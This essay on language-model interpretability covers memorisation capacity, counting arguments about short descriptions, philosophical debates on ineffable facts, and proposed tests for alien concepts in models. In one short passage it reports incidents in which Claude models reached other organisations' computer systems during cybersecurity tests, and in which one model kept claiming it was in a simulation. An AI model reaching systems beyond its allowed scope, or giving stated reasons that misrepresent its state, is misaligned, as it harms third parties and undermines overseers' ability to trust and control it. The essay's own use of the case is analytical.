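A neuron like this has a clear label, but the label "Barack Obama" only identifies a row in the table. A reader can't use it to work out what that row contains or to predict the next row.

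The contents of a row don't seem to be stored in a single place either. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as one about Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They replaced the activations for her name with those for Bill Gates in some layers, and looked for a minimal set of layers they could leave unaltered and still have the model answer "German". Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and the model could usually recover the same fact through a different set.

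### Bits per weight

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models can memorise by training them on random strings, so that there was nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which amounts to 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits. They calculated how many fewer bits it would take to store the strings with the trained model's help, and counted that saving as the amount memorised. As they added strings, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

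The number of bits stored per weight depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found between 2.0 and 2.2 for their larger sets of random facts. The largest set had 49,920 facts, each with 16,640 possible answers, so each fact took about 14 bits and the whole set about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned them all had about 321,000 weights, of which only 4,617 were outside the embeddings. Storing all the facts in those 4,617 would have taken about 150 bits per weight, so the embeddings must have held most of the information.

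By comparison, the table of athletes' sports is tiny, at 1,500 × log₂(3) ≈ 2,400 bits. At 2 bits per weight, storing it would take only 1,200 of Pythia's 2.8 billion weights. Anyone could read the whole list in about an hour, but the Google DeepMind team wanted to know how the network stores it and looks up each athlete's sport.

### Most tables have no short description

Suppose a network has memorised a yes or a no for each of 1,000 names in a fixed order. The table takes 1,000 bits to write down, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables. A description more than 10 bits shorter than the table has at most 989 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

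1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1

Each description specifies only one table, so the short descriptions cover less than 2⁹⁹⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1/1,024 of the tables.

The same limit applies to English. In an alphabet of 32 characters, including spaces and punctuation, each character carries at most 5 bits, so texts of up to 197 characters can describe fewer than one table in 30,000. Most strings of characters are gibberish, so a readable description would usually have to be much longer.

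This limit applies to networks too. With K names and V possible answers for each, there are Vᴷ possible tables. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a type of network able to store any of these tables needs a number of weights at least proportional to K × log V.

This argument is about the length of a description. The table can always be written out in 1,000 bits, so no behaviour is inexpressible, unlike in the infinite version of the argument that Pierucci and colleagues use.

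### What a new name saves

If we call the table "T", a listener told that "the network has memorised T" still needs the definition of T to know what the network will answer for the 417th name. For nearly every table, that definition takes about 1,000 bits. If the speaker instead defines T by referring to the network, the listener has to run the network to find the answer, so the missing bits are in its weights.

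A name does save repetition. Spelling out the 1,000-bit table in fifty sentences would take 50,000 bits. Defining a 10-bit name once and using it 50 times takes 1,000 + 50 × 10 = 1,500 bits. This saving is much like the brevity that Hewitt and colleagues hope to gain from new words, but it comes from reusing the definition, not from shortening it.

Inventing a whole new language doesn't help either. To turn its descriptions into the old language, people need a set of translation rules. For every table,

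shortest description in the old language ≤ shortest description in the new language + c

where c is the length of the rules and does not depend on the table. A language with a one-letter word for T makes T very short to write, but its translation rules must contain T, so for nearly every table c is itself about 1,000 bits.

The phrase "the first table that no English text under 200 characters describes" is itself under 200 characters, so it cannot describe a table without contradicting itself. This is a version of the Berry paradox, which arises because English has no exact rule for what counts as describing something. A formal language with such a rule avoids the contradiction, but no general procedure can find the length of the shortest description in it. We can therefore know that almost all tables lack a short description and still be unable to tell whether a particular table has one.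 A table that looks random might be the first 1,000 binary digits of π, which a short program can produce.

### Lists with rules and exceptions

The counting argument concerns tables drawn from all possible tables, but networks learn mostly from text and photographs that are full of regularities. The Google DeepMind team give the example of English plurals, where most nouns add "s" but exceptions such as "child" have to be memorised. Suppose 950 of 1,000 nouns follow the rule. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose the 50 exceptions, so stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes around 300 bits instead of 1,000.

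Networks use such regularities. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller models could learn the same number of facts when the facts were symmetric, such as "A is a sibling of B" and "B is a sibling of A". Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text began to generalise once the data exceeded what they could memorise.

A network trained on a list of separate facts may learn more than the list. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found that such networks often arrange their embeddings to reflect relations across the whole set, including between things that never appeared together in training. They did so even when a plain lookup would have been simpler.

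Some facts about the world are close to arbitrary. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits to specify, because general knowledge narrows it only to roughly 500 possible years. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found no significant improvement over time in how many such facts models of a given size could recall, although small models have become much better at reasoning. A feature dictionary can also easily miss rare facts like these, leaving them in its reconstruction error.

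### Explaining the storage without shortening the list

An explanation of a memorised table can describe how the network stores the entries and leave the entries themselves as a list. Garcia and colleagues give a rule that works for any table. In its simplest form, it multiplies the numbers for each name by the numbers for its answer and adds up the results. Suppose basketball is +1 and baseball is −1, and the table has a basketball player at (1, 0) and a baseball player at (0.6, 0.8). The weights are then

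1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

The reading for the first player is 0.4, and for the second it is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.4. Both have the right sign, but they are closer to zero than 1 and −1 because the two players' numbers overlap. The rule explains why similar entries interfere with each other and why a network makes mistakes when it stores too many of them.

The full method transforms the names first, which lets the network store many more entries. Garcia and colleagues also changed the facts stored in a small transformer by replacing the part that held its table. This worked almost perfectly, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when the researchers changed a tenth of the facts.

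They also prove that, under mild conditions, the same kind of formula can reproduce what any network part of this type does with its stored examples. Because the proof covers every such part, it doesn't show what the individual neurons in Pythia's five layers contribute. But each entry in the athletes' table is already a plain English sentence, such as "George Brett plays baseball", and the model presumably learned it because its training text contained that fact.

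## Whether some facts lie beyond every human language

Anyone can state the athletes' table in plain English, and even a random table can be stated with a long enough description. A stronger claim is that people could never state some facts about a network, however much time, memory and new vocabulary they had.

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, distinguishes two kinds of ineffable fact. The distances between all pairs of grains of sand on Earth make up one fact that he calls "de facto" ineffable, because people can state every part of it but don't have time to state it all. A completely ineffable fact is one that people couldn't state even with unlimited time and memory. Being ineffable also differs from being unknowable. As Hofweber notes in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2016), nobody will ever find out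 whether the number of *T. rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but both answers are easy to state.

### More sets than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue by counting. A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. We can list all such strings from shortest to longest, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order. With 26 letters, the list starts with 26 one-letter strings, followed by 676 two-letter strings. The list never ends, but every string has a whole-number position in it, so mathematicians call the collection countable.

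If each entry in a network's activation at one layer can be any real number, the layer has infinitely many possible states. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", holds in some of these states and not in others, so we can treat it as the set of states in which it holds.

There are more of these sets than there are descriptions, by an argument that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Let z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on be the states whose first entry is 1, 2, 3 and so on, with zeros elsewhere. Let D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on be the sets that the descriptions pick out, in the order of the list. Then define a new set S:

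zₙ is in S exactly when zₙ is not in Dₙ

S differs from D₁ over z₁, from D₂ over z₂, and so on without end. No description on the list picks out S.

The argument doesn't apply directly to real networks, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, because computers store numbers with finite precision. If an activation has two entries with four possible values each, there are 16 states and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of states. Sixteen yes-or-no answers, one for each state, specify any one of these sets. For a large model the list of answers would be extremely long but finite, so the problem is again length.

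Pierucci and colleagues also stress that most sets of states are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. They reserve the word "representation" for structures that track some regularity across many contexts and affect the model's computation. We can't show by counting that any representation, in this sense, lacks a description.

There is reason to think that any set of states a network can pick out has a finite description. If a network with a finite weights file can tell the states in a set from all other states, then its weights and the rule for reading its answer together form such a description.

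### An extension for each fact

A richer language can describe S in one line because it can express which set each description in the original language picks out. The original language can't express this, since a language that could do so for all its own descriptions would lead to contradictions.

It is therefore important to distinguish two claims:

For each fact, some extension of our language expresses it.

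Some extension of our language expresses every fact.

A proof that no single language can express every fact doesn't show that some fact is beyond every language, because each fact that one language misses may be expressible in another. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, although no whole number is larger than all the others.

A theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s illustrates the difference. Suppose a formal language with ordinary logic can talk about its own sentences, and suppose it has a word "true" that fits this pattern for every sentence p:

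"p" is true if and only if p

The language can then form a sentence, λ, that amounts to "λ is not true". Putting λ into the pattern gives "λ is true if and only if λ is not true", which is a contradiction. So a consistent language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. A richer language can define truth for the first language, but a third is needed to define it for the second, and so on. Each language in the series has another that defines truth for it, but no language in the series defines truth for all of them.

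English already contains the word "true", so it isn't clear that English belongs in such a series. Hofweber, in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, discusses a similar argument about which things a predicate applies to. A language that can't say what its predicates apply to fails to express some properties, while a language that can, like English, leads to paradoxes. He concludes that the argument reveals a problem with paradoxes that everyone has to solve, rather than a limit on what English can express.

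For sets of states, the first claim is easy to satisfy in theory, because we can add a name for any set that lacks one. But people can use the name only if they have a way to fix what it refers to, and we can't tell from the counting argument when they do.

### Diet Pepsi in Ancient Greek

In *The unthinkable and the ineffable* (2025), the philosopher Alexander Pruss distinguishes two ways of extending a language. A weak extension defines a term using existing words, while a strong extension requires something outside language, such as pointing. Pruss holds that people can think some things that only a strong extension can express.

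Hofweber gives an example of how much pointing can add. Ancient Greek had no phrase that meant "tasting better than Diet Pepsi". But an ancient Greek with a glass of it in front of him could have used the Greek for "tasting better than this". Hofweber therefore separates three senses in which a language can express a property:

- A phrase of the language expresses it on every occasion.
- Speakers can express it in situations they are actually in.
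- Speakers could express it in some possible situation, where "this" may stand for any object at all.

Ancient Greek can express the property only in the third sense.

He uses this sense to answer counting arguments. There are more real numbers than phrases, so most properties of the form "larger than r" have no phrase of their own. But "larger than this" expresses every one of them if "this" can stand for any number. The same reply works for sets of network states, if we treat them as objects, because "belongs to this" expresses membership of any set. This standard is generous because nobody has to be able to point to the number or set in question. The phrase "belongs to this" also doesn't describe the set it refers to.

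In another of Hofweber's examples, which is closer to interpretability, English speakers in 1600 had no word for quarks. On one account he considers, later speakers could introduce the word as "the kind of thing that causes these effects on the measuring instrument". A researcher can likewise refer to "whatever makes this feature active". If that counts as expressing what the feature represents, people can already do this for every feature they can locate, including those they don't understand.

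Hofweber recognises that the question could be made too easy. We could borrow a predicate from aliens and might represent something with it even if we had no idea what it meant. Aliens could also name any truth t, and we could then say "t is true". He excludes names for whole facts because otherwise people could express everything by borrowing names.

### Squirrels, aliens and fractions

Perhaps the most compelling argument for ineffable facts, according to Hofweber, compares people with simpler creatures. In Hofweber's version, a squirrel cannot represent the fact that social media are central to marketing. We can imagine aliens as far beyond us as we are beyond the squirrel, and they could list facts that we cannot represent. The argument doesn't require the aliens to exist, because the facts would be there anyway.

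He adds that human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, so we have little reason to expect them to be suited to everything. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if people could represent every fact, unless something explained it.

Hofweber explores what a fact beyond every human language might be like by asking what a helpful alien who had mastered our language would be unable to tell us. If we had no word for an object, the alien could teach us its name. A missing sentence structure would be a more serious obstacle. For example, "The model refused because it detected a threat" joins two sentences with "because", and we can't replace it with a simple statement that some object has some property. People happen to have "because", but they may lack other ways of combining ideas that are needed to state some facts.

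If such facts exist, we need to explain why we never seem to run into them. Hofweber imagines a creature with concepts only for things whose English names begin with "b", which would constantly notice things it couldn't describe. People don't seem to be in that position. He explains the difference by comparing us to beings who know only whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Every question they can ask has an answer they can state, such as 7 × 8 = 56 or 8 − 10 = −2. Without division, they would never come across ½, even though infinitely many fractions lie between any two of their numbers.

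Human thought may be closed in a similar way. Under what Hofweber calls the sub-algebra hypothesis, people who can represent an event can generally also represent its causes and explanation. Facts that no human language can express would then matter for sweeping claims, such as the claim that everything is material, but hardly at all for ordinary questions.

If true, this hypothesis would be good news for interpretability, because people who can describe a model refusing a request should also be able to state why it refused. But the hypothesis rests partly on the observation that inquiry never seems to reach a fact that can't be stated. Most of that inquiry had nothing to do with neural networks, so they could be an exception.

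### What "every fact" means

Despite these arguments, Hofweber rejects ineffable facts. His reason concerns the words "something" and "everything". If I need an assistant, then I need something, even if there is no particular person I need. "Something" here generalises over the ways of completing the sentence "I need …" rather than picking out a member of a collection.

He thinks that talk about facts works in the same way. "Every fact is expressible" then amounts to an endless statement:

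that snow is white is expressible, and that 7 is prime is expressible, and …

There is one clause for each sentence of the speaker's own language, so every clause is true. The full version also lets words such as "this" stand for any object, to deal with the real numbers. If this is right, the aliens in the earlier argument are impossible, because even aliens with better spaceships than ours couldn't represent more facts than we can.

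Hofweber is aware that this sounds like cheating. He compares it to someone claiming to own everything, but using "everything" to mean only their own possessions. He replies that he isn't leaving any facts out, because on his view there is no independent collection of facts for "every" to range over. Whether people talk about facts this way is a largely empirical question about language, and he thinks the evidence favours the view that they do.

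Another problem is that a community with a much poorer language could use the same argument to prove that it could express everything. Hofweber responds with a separate hypothesis, that all human languages can express the same things if speakers may be in any situation. Ancient Greek and English would then differ only in what speakers can say without the right objects around them. This seems plausible for human languages, which people routinely translate, but it helps little with a network, whose concepts may not come from a human language.

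Hofweber concludes that people can in principle represent every fact. Even if he is right, this is little help to interpretability researchers, because people might still be unable to understand some facts, or to describe a feature well enough to recognise new cases.

### Thoughts without words and languages without translations

Pruss argues that a language can express anything a person can think. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence that states it. So if people can't express a fact in any extension of their language, they can't think it either. For example, if one of the chess grandmasters did learn a new concept from AlphaZero, we can give that concept a name.

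Pruss points out a gap in the argument. Someone may be able to think a certain fact only while thinking others, and then we would have no way to specify which of them "Xyzzies" states. He considers this plausible for facts that only God can think, but less so for human thoughts. The same problem arises in practice with networks, since one activation usually contains many features and "what the model is representing here" doesn't single out any of them. Researchers can sometimes separate the features by changing one direction at a time.

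The argument also leaves open how anyone else would learn to understand the new sentence. Bob can repeat "Xyzzies" and even know that it is true without knowing what Alice was thinking.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a different objection in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. If we could not translate any of a creature's sounds into our language, he argued, we would have no reason to call them a language. We recognise speech by working out what the speakers believe and mean, and doing that is already translating them. According to Hofweber, Davidson's theory of meaning rules out a language that we could never translate.

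In one reply to Davidson, Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) describes a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. Its inhabitants could use Davidson's reasoning to dismiss the idea of truths beyond their understanding, and they would be mistaken. A second reply is that if we could translate most of a language, we would have good reason to think the rest was meaningful too. Davidson also argued against partial failures of translation, on the grounds that we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. But partial failure is the more relevant case here, because language models write readable English.

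Activations may not form a language at all, so we need some other reason to think that they represent anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For an activation pattern to represent a property Z:

- it must carry information about Z;
- the model must use that information;
- it must be able to misrepresent Z, so that researchers can alter the pattern and make the model treat an input as having Z when it doesn't.

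All three conditions refer to Z, which is a problem if nobody can say what Z is. Defining Z as "whatever makes this pattern appear" would fail the third condition, because Z would then be present by definition whenever the pattern appeared, and the pattern could never be wrong. This is a version of Davidson's challenge. A stable pattern that affects a model's behaviour is evidence of a mechanism, but we need an independent way to identify Z before we can say that the mechanism represents something.

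In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that what a system's states are about depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history and the function its states have acquired. Human words work this way too, since people could talk about gold long before they knew its chemistry. On this view, Z might be something in the training data that the pattern came to track because tracking it improved the model's predictions. The pattern could then misfire on an unusual input, and researchers could identify Z by studying the data as well as the activations. Since people wrote most of that data, they may well already have a word for Z, though this isn't guaranteed.

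### The conjecture of explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that models have few important alien concepts, and they call this hope the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system such as a neural network that has learned general explanations, though they may need a lot of time, good explanations and memory aids. In its weak form, it is that people can understand most of what is important.

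The principle is modelled on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Similarly, perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other mind of the same kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define these kinds and to prove or refute the principle.

The comparison with computers is not enough to prove explanatory optimism, because a person could simulate a network by doing its arithmetic and still not understand it. A proof would have to show that there are explanations people could use.

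The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the fraction of variance explained, but the Jacobian lens experiments showed that people could understand most of the variance and still miss what determines a model's reports.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers should consider changing the direction of their work if someone refutes even the weak form of the principle.

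### Looking for a xeno-representation

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They regard whether any exist as an empirical question, and propose looking for structures with three properties: researchers can find the structure reliably across many inputs, changing it has a reproducible effect on the model, and attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers even though the structure is stable.

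Much of their proposal concerns the second property. Researchers who search through thousands of structures and outcomes will find some striking coincidences, so they should choose a candidate on one set of data and test it on another, with a procedure fixed in advance. They should also compare the candidate's effect with that of random directions of the same size. When they remove it, they need to justify what they put in its place, because setting it to zero doesn't necessarily mean the representation is absent.

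To weigh the results, Pierucci and colleagues suggest a Bayes factor:

BF = P(data, if the candidate has an effect of its own) / P(data, if it has none)

The second possibility still allows for differences in context and for the general disruption that any intervention causes. Results that are 20 times as probable under the first possibility as under the second would be good evidence that the structure does something in particular, but they would have no bearing on whether people could understand it.

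Researchers could also study a candidate's geometry, and might find that it lies closer to one known representation than to another, or that combining it with a second representation predicts a third. A xeno-representation could therefore have a name, known effects and a detailed mathematical description even if no one could say what it is about.

Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples but no confirmed case. One imagined feature is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. "Something overturns an expectation" roughly covers these, but the model's distinction might be more precise. Another imagined feature, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a letter. Pierucci and colleagues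 admit that people could describe the echoid completely, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition.

Pierucci and colleagues also discuss real incidents in which Claude models reached other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. They use this case to show that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its internal state, and they warn against treating it as evidence of a xeno-representation.

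The third property, that no human concept fits the structure, is the hardest to establish because a poor description can have many ordinary causes. The automatic labeller may have missed a simple pattern. The structure may be one piece of a larger shape, like a single segment of the circle of weekdays. Or its effect may be an accident of the weights, as with the random numbers that made a model prefer elephants. In all these cases a structure could be stable, affect behaviour and have a bad label. No number of failed labels can prove the third property, because it covers every concept that people have or could acquire.

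A better test would be the one Kim and colleagues proposed for machine concepts, in which people study a concept and then predict whether it applies to new inputs. People who succeeded would have learned a concept they could name by pointing to examples. Failure would be stronger evidence than a bad label, but researchers would still need to check whether the pattern was just too long or complicated to learn in the time available.

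### Why a search guided by labels would miss one

Linear probes and persona vectors start from a concept that people already have. Feature dictionaries are more open-ended, but researchers often judge the features by how well a short label predicts their activations.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 1,000 have no human counterpart. If 70% of the features with a counterpart get good labels and none of the others do, a researcher who keeps only the well-labelled features will have 6,300, all with human counterparts. If every feature had a counterpart, she would have 7,000. She could not tell from the list alone which situation she was in.

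Pierucci and colleagues call the lack of unfamiliar findings a "Fermi paradox", after the question of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for familiar things. That is a good reason not to conclude that unfamiliar features are rare just because the known ones are familiar, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar features are common. Since models learn mainly from human writing, we should expect their concepts to overlap heavily with human concepts.

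The alternative is to select structures for their effects on the model and keep those with poor labels. Paulo and colleagues found a feature for reputation words that would have looked promising at first, because it had a clear effect and a poor label, but the effect was easy to describe in English.
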